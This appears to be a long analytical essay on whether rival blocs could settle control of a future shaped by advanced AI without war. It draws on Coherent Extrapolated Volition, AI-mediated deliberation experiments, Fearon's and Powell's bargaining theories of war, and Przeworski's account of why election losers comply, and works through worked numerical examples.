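CEV would correct people's wishes before combining them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

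An AI system running CEV would predict what everyone now alive would want if they:

- knew more, as in Fred's case;
- thought faster, and so noticed better ways of getting what they want;
- were more the people they wish they were;
- had grown up farther together, so that the prediction includes how people would influence one another.

The third change goes well beyond correcting facts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by the killing, so Fred's volition does not include it.

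Such predictions would often be poor, and Yudkowsky named three ways to measure this. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if given one but complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

### How CEV would find agreement

The AI would act on wishes that cohere. In Yudkowsky's account, coherence rises as more people want something and want it more strongly, and falls as more people oppose it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence is not a majority vote. CEV therefore needs the same interpersonal comparisons as the weighted sum, and the essay gives no formula for making them.

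Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a bad reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. None of the three settlements would be likely to get enough agreement, since each is the worst outcome for one bloc. A ban on a weapon that all three blocs fear would be much more likely to get it.

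Where wishes stay opposed, the AI would leave the matter open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the proposal, gives the example of people who all want not to be killed by a runaway AI but like different pizza toppings. CEV should prevent the killing and let people choose their own toppings. If CEV found no agreement even about the killing, then according to the article, the designers must have defined people's wishes badly.

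An AI can harmlessly leave disagreements about pizza unresolved, because everyone can have what they like. But if two blocs claim the same province and their wishes about it never cohere, doing nothing favors whoever already holds it, and the other bloc must decide whether to fight for it.

Yudkowsky called CEV an initial dynamic, a first procedure for asking humanity what it wanted next, which might be a constitution, a legislature or a different AI. He changed his mind about the rules for coherence while writing the essay. If every change required so much agreement, people could hardly ever escape the programmers' first design, so he thought a sufficiently strong win might have to be able to rewrite the whole system, and the parties to a settlement would want to know how strong.

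### If the better-informed majority is selfish

Extrapolation might reveal that most people are worse than they seem. Yudkowsky considers a world in which only 20% of people care about kindness even after extrapolation. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing. They might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%.

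He accepted that CEV allowed this. A bill of rights would prevent it, but he refused to write one into the first procedure because he expected at least three of any ten rights he chose to be wrong. He also thought imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world. He suggested a Last Judge as a possible safeguard, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or shut the project down.

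Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The AI first works out everyone's CEV, and then the CEV of the people who contributed to the project, which can only accept or reject the first result. If it rejects that result, the AI repeats the calculation, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the new result is also rejected, the AI shuts down.

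Either safeguard lets a few people veto what the rest of humanity wants, so CEV with a safeguard is no longer simple aggregation. Without a safeguard, a bloc of 20% would have to trust that the other 80% are kinder than they appear to be.

### Why rivals might agree to CEV

One of Yudkowsky's aims was to give people no reason to fight over what the first powerful AI is built to do. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would dislike a figure halfway between the two. They could still agree to program the AI with good methods of reasoning and let it find the answer.

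Yudkowsky applies the same idea to bitter enemies. He imagines skilled al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. But they could advise him to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, because they expect that people would embrace Islam if they knew more. They would then have a reason to take that advice themselves.

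This agreement would be spurious unanimity, like Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake. Each side accepts CEV because it expects to win, but they cannot both be right, and the loser may abandon the agreement when the result appears. Arbital concedes that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never reveals the answer. But people would soon see who was governing the disputed province, and that would reveal the answer.

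Anyone designing CEV also has to decide whose wishes count and how much. Arbital's article favours equal weight for everyone alive, as a simple rule that most people could accept. An unsigned comment published with the article disputes this, arguing that a rich person might want weights that follow present influence, and an old-fashioned person might want to count everybody who has ever lived. The commenter adds that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.

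One answer is that AI will make everyone so rich that it won't matter how much weight each person's preferences get. The commenter accepts this for people who only want to live happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for the same resources.

### The case against wide convergence

CEV could settle large questions only if people's improved wishes overlapped on them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that these wishes would overlap. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. Peace requires less than that, since people can live peacefully while agreeing on something false. But most of their arguments are about whether people would agree at all, so they still apply.

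People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and freedom to run their own lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence that their views would converge, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both fund a hospital, because it is an early step towards both goals. With far more powerful technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which the second would regard as a disaster.

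People also have reasons to hide or abandon unusual views. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Some present agreement may therefore depend on groups needing to trade and avoid conflict with their neighbours, and might weaken if they no longer needed each other.

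Another argument for expecting disagreement to grow is that nobody has yet thought about morality for very long. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres will end up close together whichever way they go, but if they each walk 100 miles, a small difference in direction will put them far apart. Advanced technology would let people's moral views move further from where they started, because people could alter their own minds and take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

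Better advice would remove many errors, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would follow it. Someone choosing a birthday present for their partner may suspect that, after centuries of moral reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special weight, but few people would cancel the present for that reason. Politicians also choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their goals rather than whether those goals are right.

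Their main argument is that disagreement could persist whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do exist, the truth may strike most people as alien, and people may avoid learning it, or learn it and not care. If they don't, there is no guarantee that different people will reach the same conclusions after reflection. Even two people who both decided to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to follow an argument.

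### How strong the replies are

The best argument that disagreement would shrink is that much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and evidence could settle that. Others may disagree because of reasoning errors they would admit once someone pointed them out. AI systems should be good at correcting both kinds of mistake. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, so argument can correct some mistaken beliefs. But their result is little evidence that discussion would resolve disagreements between people who want different things.

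Optimists can also point to Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human brains may be badly suited to philosophy. If so, centuries of deadlock are poor evidence about what a much better thinker could resolve. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that AI will probably reason about ethics better than any human. But they reply that people who start from different values, and who approve of different ways of reflecting, could still reach different conclusions without making any mistake.

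History offers some support for convergence. The World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, finds that as societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work, their values tend to become more secular and put more weight on self-expression. If education and experience caused this shift, more of both might continue it. But it may have happened because liberal societies did better economically, or because global trade rewards conformity. Either pressure might disappear in an economy that no longer needed human labour. Many past reforms also came about because the victims protested. Chickens cannot protest, and designers could prevent digital minds from ever wanting to.

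The image of the two walkers shows how moral views could diverge, but it isn't evidence that they will. Two people walking at random drift apart, but they would come closer together if they were heading for the same landmark. The dispute is about whether anything similarly guides moral reflection towards the same views, so using the image to argue for divergence assumes part of the conclusion.

A peaceful order needs much less agreement than Moorhouse and MacAskill are looking for. They want a future that achieves most of the value it could, and they think only a narrow range of futures would do so, whereas a peace settlement only has to be better for each side than war. Yudkowsky did not expect complete convergence either. He thought a single unifying moral theory was quite unlikely, and guessed that people's improved wishes would agree most where the need was most obvious.

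Together, these arguments make it fairly plausible that people would come to agree on basic protections, but doubtful that they would agree on how to use everything else. People with almost any goal have reason to want protection from plague and massacre, but that does not settle who should own the other galaxies. Two people can understand each other's claims to a piece of land perfectly and both still want it.

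### The Habermas Machine

Nobody can yet run the extrapolation that CEV calls for, but researchers can measure how an hour of discussion affects disagreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a Google DeepMind system that helps groups write a shared statement. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The experiments involved 5,734 UK adults, most recruited through an online platform.

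In groups of about five, each person wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule that stops near-copies from splitting the vote then picked the best drafts. The members, who never spoke to one another, ranked these drafts, criticised the winner in private, and ranked a set of revised statements.

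The first test compared the system with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, a sixth person acted as mediator and also wrote a statement, and could earn a bonus if the group preferred it. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and neither statement went through a round of criticism.

People may prefer a statement because it is well written, so Tessler and colleagues also asked participants for their own positions before and after the discussions. They scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, which gives 20 for a group split 3–2 and 60 for one split 4–1. Among 1,692 people in 349 groups, the average score rose by about 8 points. If nobody is neutral, one person switching to the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so one such switch in every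 five discussions would produce the average rise.

Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their average agreement did not change. An exploratory analysis found a similar narrowing of disagreement when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so mediation may matter more than whether a person or a machine does it.

Participants reported no change of view after 60% of the discussions and said they had moved closer to the group after 30%. The majority gained supporters in 29–32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority did in 20–26%. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

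Tessler and colleagues then recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. In three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023, every group discussed the same nine questions. This design could show whether separate groups moved in the same direction, as they should if discussion leads people towards a common answer. They did so on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
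|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not move. Even if people's views move in the same direction, the country may still be as divided, since a rise from 39% to 51% on asylum leaves about half the participants unpersuaded.

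### How far the experiment reaches

The sessions included no expert testimony or fact-checking, by the machine or anyone else, so the experiment tested mediated discussion but largely not the effect of better information. Participants rated their positions only immediately before and after the discussions, so it is unknown whether any changes lasted. The researchers also removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, so the most bitter disputes may be missing.

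The participants had little at stake because their answers did not change the retirement age or the minimum wage, though some of them would care personally about these issues. In the real negotiation, Bloc 2 would be giving up territory and would have good reason to misstate its views if that got it a better final text. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input. They leave open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real, and whether trust in the machine would survive political conflict.

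They also explain that "common ground" can mean statements people accept for the sake of a conversation without believing them. A group might endorse a text because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a text can be useful before a negotiation because it shows the parties what they still have to settle.

Other critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a review, reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, in which people reason freely and consensus is not the purpose. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that choosing the training data, target and voting rule already means taking a view of what deliberation is for.

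People may also refuse to use such a system. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show them any output, so it measured their expectations, not their experience. Those expectations could still keep some parties away, and every powerful party must accept the settlement.

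In a group of billions rather than five, a statement that pleases everyone may be too bland to decide anything. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest building agreement in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. Each cluster of ten tables would combine its statements, and the ten clusters would then look for agreement among themselves. Participants could inspect the statement at each stage.

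This could distort the result if each stage followed only its majority. Six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, 216 people in all, could prevail over the other 784. The machine is supposed to include minority views, and random seating would make such an extreme case very unlikely, though nations would not be seated at random.

### Public input on how AI should behave

Other projects have asked the public about AI systems themselves. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues used public input to choose principles for training a language model. In the "moral graph" study, 500 Americans said which values a chatbot should act on in difficult conversations, and which of those values they thought wiser in a given situation. In 2025 OpenAI collected public views on how its models should behave, as part of work it calls collective alignment.

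The moral graph is the most relevant to CEV because it records whether people see the same changes of value as improvements. If people who started with different values agreed about which were wiser, that would be some evidence that reflection leads them in the same direction. Surveys of which principles people support can show only where their views overlap now.

All three projects concern a chatbot's conduct, where agreement is easy because a tactful answer to one user takes nothing away from anybody else. Members of rival blocs might agree completely on how a chatbot should speak to a grieving person and still want the same province. High approval in such studies would support using public input to set a chatbot's principles, but it would be weak evidence about who should hold land or command an army.

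### Evidence from conflicts with real losers

Kidney transplants come closer to a conflict of interest, because a kidney that goes to one patient is lost to another. Tessler and colleagues describe how people in the United States grew concerned in the early 2000s that the allocation system was unfair to the elderly and gave too little weight to medical urgency. A process that took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation produced a new formula that weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

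The kidney example is encouraging because people discussed a scarce resource on which lives depended and arrived at a rule that many of them accepted. But blocs with armies could gain something by rejecting a rule, while patients who lost priority could not get a kidney by wrecking the system. Everyone on the list also needed some system to exist.

A better test would involve parties who each stand to lose something valuable. Researchers could give several separate groups the same dispute over land or money and measure each party's position at the start, after both sides accept the same evidence, after a mediated discussion, and a year later. If ignorance causes most conflict, the parties' positions should move closer when they accept the evidence and remain close a year later, and every group should reach roughly the same settlement. CEV would then look much more promising. If the parties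 agreed on every fact and still made incompatible demands, or if the groups reached different settlements, Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubts would look stronger.

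## Whether those who lose would keep to the settlement

Even if the three blocs came to agree on every fact through discussion, each of the three settlements would still leave one bloc with a utility of 0. Inside a country, courts and police make most losers comply. No court or police force has that power over the blocs, so a losing bloc will comply only if it expects a war to leave it even worse off.

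### Why rational parties fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should nearly always be a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to make one. He imagines two people dividing $100. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon shows that such deals exist whenever the two sides agree on the odds, can divide the stakes as finely as they like, and would not rather gamble for everything than take a fair share.

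An explanation of a war must therefore show why the two sides reached none of the deals that would have suited both. Pointing out that both wanted the same province, or that no world government stopped them from fighting, is not enough.

Private information is one reason. If both people are sure of winning, each expects $100 − $20 = $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon argued that rational parties with the same evidence would agree on the odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, such as how well a secret weapon works. The other side has little reason to believe a party that simply says what it knows, because every party gains in a negotiation by seeming stronger or more determined than it is. Proving the claim can ruin the advantage, because an enemy who has seen the plan for a surprise attack can prepare for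 it.

Dividing the world among the three blocs by strength (40% X, 35% Y and 25% Z) would give Bloc 2 a utility of 5.75, against 3.75 from a war. But if Bloc 2 wrongly believes that it has a 70% chance of winning and the others have 15% each, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.15 × 9 − 2 = 6.35 from a war, so it rejects a division it would have accepted had it known the true odds.

Private information explains how wars start better than why they last. Powell (2006) notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 lasted at least ten. Yet Fearon had found that after a few years both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve. Better information can also start a war rather than prevent it. Powell points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

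Parties may also fight because they cannot bind themselves to a deal. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Both would benefit from a promise to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often punish a cheat the next time, but here the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

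The same problem arises over the $100 if attacking first gives an 80% chance of winning. A surprise attack is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60, so each person needs at least $60 to leave the other alone, which would take $120 in total. Fearon doubted that an advantage this large had caused many wars by itself, but smaller advantages still matter because they leave fewer deals that both sides would keep.

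He thought expected changes in power caused more wars. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to divide in each of two years. A war costs each of them $20, and the winner takes everything still to be divided. Ben has an 80% chance of winning this year, but Ann is rearming and will have a 90% chance next year.

- If they fight now, Ben expects 0.8 × 200 − 20 = $140, and Ann expects 0.2 × 200 − 20 = $20.
- If they kept to a treaty that gave Ben $75 a year and Ann $25, he would get $150 and she would get $50, so both would prefer it.
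- But next year Ann could expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = $70 from a war. She would not settle for less, which would leave Ben at most $30.

Even if Ann let Ben have the whole $100 this year, he could count on no more than $130 in all, so he attacks even though neither of them is mistaken about anything. As Fearon stresses, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. In Powell's more general version, bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can get by force grows from one period to the next by more than war would waste. The amount Ann can get by force rises by $50, from $20 to $70, and a war wastes $40.

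Powell adds that a peace can cost too much to maintain. Division by strength gives each bloc exactly 2 more than fighting does. If each bloc had to spend more than 2 on weapons to deter the others forever, all three would do better to fight once.

All these arguments treat each side as if it were one person. Fearon set aside wars that leaders start because they gain while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he thought such wars very important in practice. A settlement that suited almost everyone in Bloc 2 could still fail if the bloc's generals expected to gain from a war.

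### When the loser of a lottery can fight

Some stakes seem impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne, and a dispute over which prince should take it led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could cause a rational war, but he gave them less weight than the other two causes because parties can usually pay each other, trade concessions on another issue, take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia families apparently avoided wars by holding lotteries for construction contracts.

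Powell argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. A lottery with the same odds as a war gives each side the same chance of winning without the destruction, so both should prefer it beforehand. But the loser has to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

Suppose the three blocs cannot mix X, Y and Z, and agree to hold the maximal lottery, with a 50% chance of X, 20% of Y and 30% of Z. Before the draw they expect 5.4, 4.7 and 4.0, and each prefers this to the 2.7, 3.75 or 1.3 it expects from a war. After the draw, the comparison changes:

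| Result | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Who now prefers war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 2 | Bloc 2 |
| Y | 2 | 10 | 0 | Blocs 1 and 3 |
| Z | 0 | 9 | 10 | Bloc 1 |

All three blocs can work this out before they sign, so they have little reason to trust the lottery.

A heavy enough penalty would make the losers comply. If fighting lowered each bloc's utility by 6 instead of 2, war would be worth less than 0 to every bloc, and even a bloc with a utility of 0 under the settlement would keep the peace. But someone would have to impose that penalty, and the losers would have to expect it.

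### Why losers accept elections

Losers do accept defeat in many elections, even when they have guns and the winners don't. The political scientist Adam Przeworski tried to explain this without assuming that voters share a common good or feel a duty to obey. In an essay of 1999, Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, he starts with a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The winners govern for a term and take a share x of whatever there is to divide, and the losers get 1 − x. Then they toss the coin again. A loser complies if

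(1 − x) + V > R

where V is the value it places on all the later tosses and R is what it expects from rebellion. The winners face a similar choice. They could refuse to hold the next toss, but they may do better by risking their office than by provoking a revolt. If revolt would be costly enough for both sides, the winners also have a reason not to take everything while they govern.

The three blocs could all keep to their lottery if they redrew the settlement at the end of every term. Suppose the first term makes up a tenth of what they care about. If X comes up, Bloc 2 gets nothing in that term, but the later draws make complying worth about 4.2 to it (0.9 × 4.7), which is more than the 3.75 it expects from a war. Losers under Y or Z would comply too. If Bloc 1 won with X, it would still hold the next draw, because Bloc 2 would fight a permanent X and a war is worth only 2.7 to Bloc 1.

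If the first term made up half of everything the blocs cared about, complying would be worth only 2.35 to Bloc 2, and it would fight. If the blocs held a single, permanent draw, complying would be worth 0. So a lottery that keeps the peace when the blocs repeat it can lead to war when they hold it only once. Simple aggregation applies a rule a single time, so it removes the losers' chance of winning a later term, which is their main reason to accept defeat.

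A decision can also become permanent without anyone planning it. If the winner of the first draw could use its term to build an AI system that nobody could resist, Bloc 2 would have little reason to trust the promise of a second draw and would have to treat the first as final.

Przeworski considered an alternative that bargaining theorists might suggest, dividing everything once according to strength. He thought it would fail because no contract can cover every future case. Whoever decides the cases it leaves out can use that control to weaken the others until they can no longer defend their shares. Parties therefore write down the limits they can agree on and take turns controlling the rest. An AI system might draft a far more complete contract than any lawyer could, leaving less to decide later, but the danger would remain as long as one party could choose how the system interpreted unclear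 clauses.

### Votes as a forecast of war

Voting has another advantage over tossing a coin. Przeworski argues that an election gives both sides "a reading of chances in the eventual war". If everyone is about equally strong, the side with more votes would probably win a fight. The losers learn that a rebellion would probably fail, and the winners learn how much resistance they would meet if they took too much. Przeworski cites Condorcet, who thought societies had adopted majority rule to keep the peace, by giving authority to the stronger side.

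*Voting as a Credible Threat* adds a reason why votes might predict fighting strength. One person hardly ever changes the outcome of an election by voting or of a war by volunteering. People who vote anyway may therefore be unusually willing to volunteer, so a faction that can get its supporters to vote could probably get them to fight too. On this account, elections prevent wars that overconfidence on both sides would have caused.

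An election could have corrected Bloc 2's belief that it had a 70% chance of winning. After getting 35% of the votes, it would have seen its mistake and accepted the division by strength. But Bloc 2 would still rather fight than accept X, even if it knew that it would probably lose.

Votes may also be a poor guide to what people want. In *Probabilistic Democracy*, Bas and Stone estimate a model in which voters consider what a defeated leader might do. They find that voters often re-elect leaders for fear of the conflict that might follow a defeat. A bloc that threatened to fight if it lost could gain votes in the same way, so some of its votes would reflect fear of conflict rather than support for the bloc.

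Przeworski also found that democracies had an expected life of about eight years where income per person was under $1,000 (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for prices), and eighteen years where it was between $1,001 and $2,000. When he wrote, no democracy had fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1976, which was $6,055. Democracies fell more often when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed more than once every five years but less than once every two.

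The last two findings fit his argument that losers need a real chance of another turn. People who expect AI to make everyone rich may find the income figures encouraging, since wealth mattered far more than anything else he measured. But the figures compare countries that differ in many ways besides income, so they don't prove that wealth itself made losers comply. The losers in all these countries could also hope to win the next election.

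### Elections after civil wars

Countries that have just ended a civil war offer a harder test, because the losers of the first election may still have their weapons. Brancati and Snyder (2011), in *Time to Kill*, collected data on every election after a civil war between 1945 and 2008. They used matching to compare countries that voted early with otherwise similar ones that waited, and found that voting soon after the war substantially raised the risk of another.

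*The Effect of Elections on Postconflict Peace and Reconstruction* reaches the same conclusion with a statistical model of renewed conflict and economic recovery. It finds that early elections bring violence back sooner, particularly in new democracies. Delaying the vote by two years in a new democracy, or by one year in a more established one, can help prevent this.

Brancati and Snyder describe two ways an early vote can lead back to war. Soon after a war, the armed factions are still the strongest political groups, and they campaign among the same people who fought for them. The losing faction may reject the result and start fighting again at once. Even if the loser accepts the result, the winner may govern so unfairly that it creates new grievances, and the fighting resumes years later.

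Several conditions lowered the risk. Disarming the fighters and sending peacekeepers made it harder for losers to return to war, as did a decisive victory by one side. Strong courts and a competent, honest administration also helped. Power-sharing agreements reassured both sides that they would have a place in government whatever the result. The Kofi Annan Foundation's *Elections and Peacebuilding* (2017) cites a study of peace settlements by Madhav Joshi, Erik Melander and Jason Michael Quinn, which similarly found less renewed fighting where a transitional power-sharing government, an amnesty and the release of prisoners of war preceded the vote.

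However, Brancati and Snyder argue that in the long run power-sharing can keep wartime leaders in office and harden old divisions, which can cause renewed fighting. A guaranteed place in government makes losing an election safer, but it also leaves voters with less power to remove anyone from office.

Bosnia shows how a vote can confirm a conflict without settling it. In 1990, before the war, Bosnians voted so strictly along ethnic lines that an analysis reprinted by the Kofi Annan Foundation compares the election to a poor ethnic census. Each party represented only its own group, and one group's political gain was another's loss. The peace agreement required new elections in 1996. Flavio Cotti, who chaired the European security organisation OSCE, had warned that voting too soon would give extreme nationalists a false democratic legitimacy. The nationalists who had fought the war won and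 continued the same policies.

According to the same analysis, the later improvements came from outside intervention. International forces arrested suspected war criminals and seized television transmitters, and foreign officials dismissed politicians and removed candidates from the lists. The International Crisis Group, a research organisation, instead proposed an electoral law that would make candidates seek votes from every ethnic group. A similar requirement for the three blocs would rule out pure X, Y and Z, since each is the worst outcome for one bloc, and push the parties towards a mixture.

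Liberia's 2005 election went better. A study summarised by the Kofi Annan Foundation credits the 2003 peace agreement and the transitional government that followed it. The agreement did not allow for an incumbent party, and before the vote the rebel leaders, who were most able to wreck it, had accepted what amounted to a payoff instead of facing war crimes tribunals. The candidates were therefore civilians competing on fairly equal terms, and voters judged them partly on their political and business records.

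These findings are hard to interpret because countries don't choose election dates at random. Matching can adjust for recorded differences, such as a country's income, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how badly a leader wants to go on fighting. Brancati and Snyder's *Rushing to the Polls* (2011) adds that outside powers often promote both precarious military stalemates and early elections. Some of the violence that follows early votes may therefore come from the stalemates.

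Comparisons of peace settlements with and without power-sharing could mislead in either direction. Parties that already want peace may find it easier to share power, which would make power-sharing look more effective than it is. Mediators may also insist on it in the most dangerous cases, which would make it look less effective than it is. A record of elections also leaves out every war in which the parties never held an election.

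The stakes also vary from country to country. Keels (2017), in *Oil Wealth, Post-Conflict Elections, and Postwar Peace Failure*, suggests that post-conflict elections are riskier where there is oil, because nobody can move it abroad and whoever governs controls it. Control of AI systems that could carry out nearly any decision would be a much larger prize. The three blocs would also have no outside peacekeepers, one of the best-supported safeguards, because they make up the whole population.

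### When power stops following numbers

Przeworski recognized that his argument about votes depends on the larger side having more force. He wrote that once war requires specialists and advanced equipment, a vote no longer shows who would win a fight. It still shows what people want and who might rebel, but the majority may be unable to enforce its decision.

AI could widen this gap much further. In a talk on societies of AI systems, Beren Millidge (2025) listed roughly equal power among the conditions that make cooperation worthwhile. Several parties of about equal strength can join forces against anyone who cheats, but a party much stronger than the rest can do as it likes. Millidge also points out that being stronger than any single rival takes much less power than being stronger than all rivals combined. If Bloc 3 had a 45% chance of winning a war, and the others had 30% and 25%, it would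 be the strongest bloc but still weaker than the other two together.

Voting could also break down if people could copy digital minds that had the right to vote. If Bloc 3 added 16 copies of its members for every hundred original voters, Z would become the plurality winner, with 41 votes against 40 for X. With 51 copies, Bloc 3 would have a majority, with 76 votes out of 151.

If the copies could not fight, the result would greatly overstate Bloc 3's strength, and the losers would have less reason to respect it. If they could fight, perhaps by operating weapons, the votes would again be a fair guide to who would win a war. But they would then mostly measure how much computing hardware each bloc could afford, and every bloc would have a reason to spend what it had on more voters.

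The blocs could agree to freeze their shares of the vote when they sign. That would remove the reward for copying, but it would give no voice to new minds, whose interests might count as much as anyone's. Over time, a bloc's share of the vote could also stop matching its power. If each bloc instead bargained as a single party, copying would not in itself improve its terms, although copies that made it more likely to win a war still would.

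### Whether AI could make promises binding

If AI solved the commitment problem, a settlement could survive even large differences in power. Millidge suggests that AI systems might find it very hard to deceive one another, because people or other AI systems could read their internal workings directly. He also suggests that two systems might merge and pursue a joint goal instead of trading.

Monitoring would help the gunslingers if each could see the other reaching for his gun in time to respond. It could also prevent some wars caused by private information, if a party could prove its strength without revealing its plans. But inspectors could check the system a bloc showed them and miss another hidden elsewhere. Tomasik raises a similar problem for a civilisation spread across many galaxies, where there might be nothing to stop the locals from destroying the inspectors. He thinks it would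 work better for members of every faction to live in each place and keep one another in check. He also doubts that AI systems that keep learning for billions of years would reliably retain their original goals.

Ben attacked because Ann could not commit to paying him after she had become stronger. Better information would not have helped, because they already knew everything about each other's strength and wishes. They would have needed something that made the payments regardless of what Ann later wanted, such as a machine that held the money and that neither of them could control.

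A machine like that could also make the blocs' lottery work. If it controlled all the weapons and carried out the result of the draw, Bloc 2 could not fight after drawing 0, so the lottery would be worth what the blocs expected. But Bloc 2 would also have no remedy if the machine made a mistake or its builders had cheated.

The blocs would also have to hand over their weapons without giving anyone a chance to strike. If Bloc 1 disarmed first, the others could attack it before the machine was ready, which is the gunslingers' problem again. If the blocs could verify every step, they could disarm in steps too small to give anyone a decisive advantage.

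The period before such a machine exists may be the most dangerous. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, argues that both of Fearon's main causes contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war, and that commitment problems matter more. A country that expects a rival to gain a permanent lead is in Ben's position. It needs to believe only that the rival will later be able to dictate terms, not that the rival will attack.

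### A bloc that would almost certainly win

Suppose AI gives Bloc 3 a 90% chance of winning a war and leaves the other two blocs with 5% each, while everyone's wishes and the cost of war stay the same. Fighting is then worth:

- Bloc 1: 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.90 × 0 − 2 = −1.4
- Bloc 2: 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.90 × 9 − 2 = 6.6
- Bloc 3: 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.90 × 10 − 2 = 7.1

| Arrangement | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Does every bloc prefer it to war? |
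|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting at the new odds | −1.4 | 6.6 | 7.1 | |
| Earlier Nash division (40% X, 5% Y, 55% Z) | 4.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 | No |
| Pure Z | 0 | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| New Nash division (about 1% X, 99% Z) | 0.1 | 8.9 | 9.9 | Yes |
| A more generous division (24% X, 76% Z) | 2.4 | 6.8 | 8.1 | Yes |

The earlier Nash division fails because Blocs 2 and 3 now both expect more from a war than from the division. Bloc 2 has hardly any chance of winning, but it values Z at 9, so it would be happy for Bloc 3 to win. Pure Z would keep the peace. Bloc 1 would get nothing from it, but would do worse by fighting a hopeless war.

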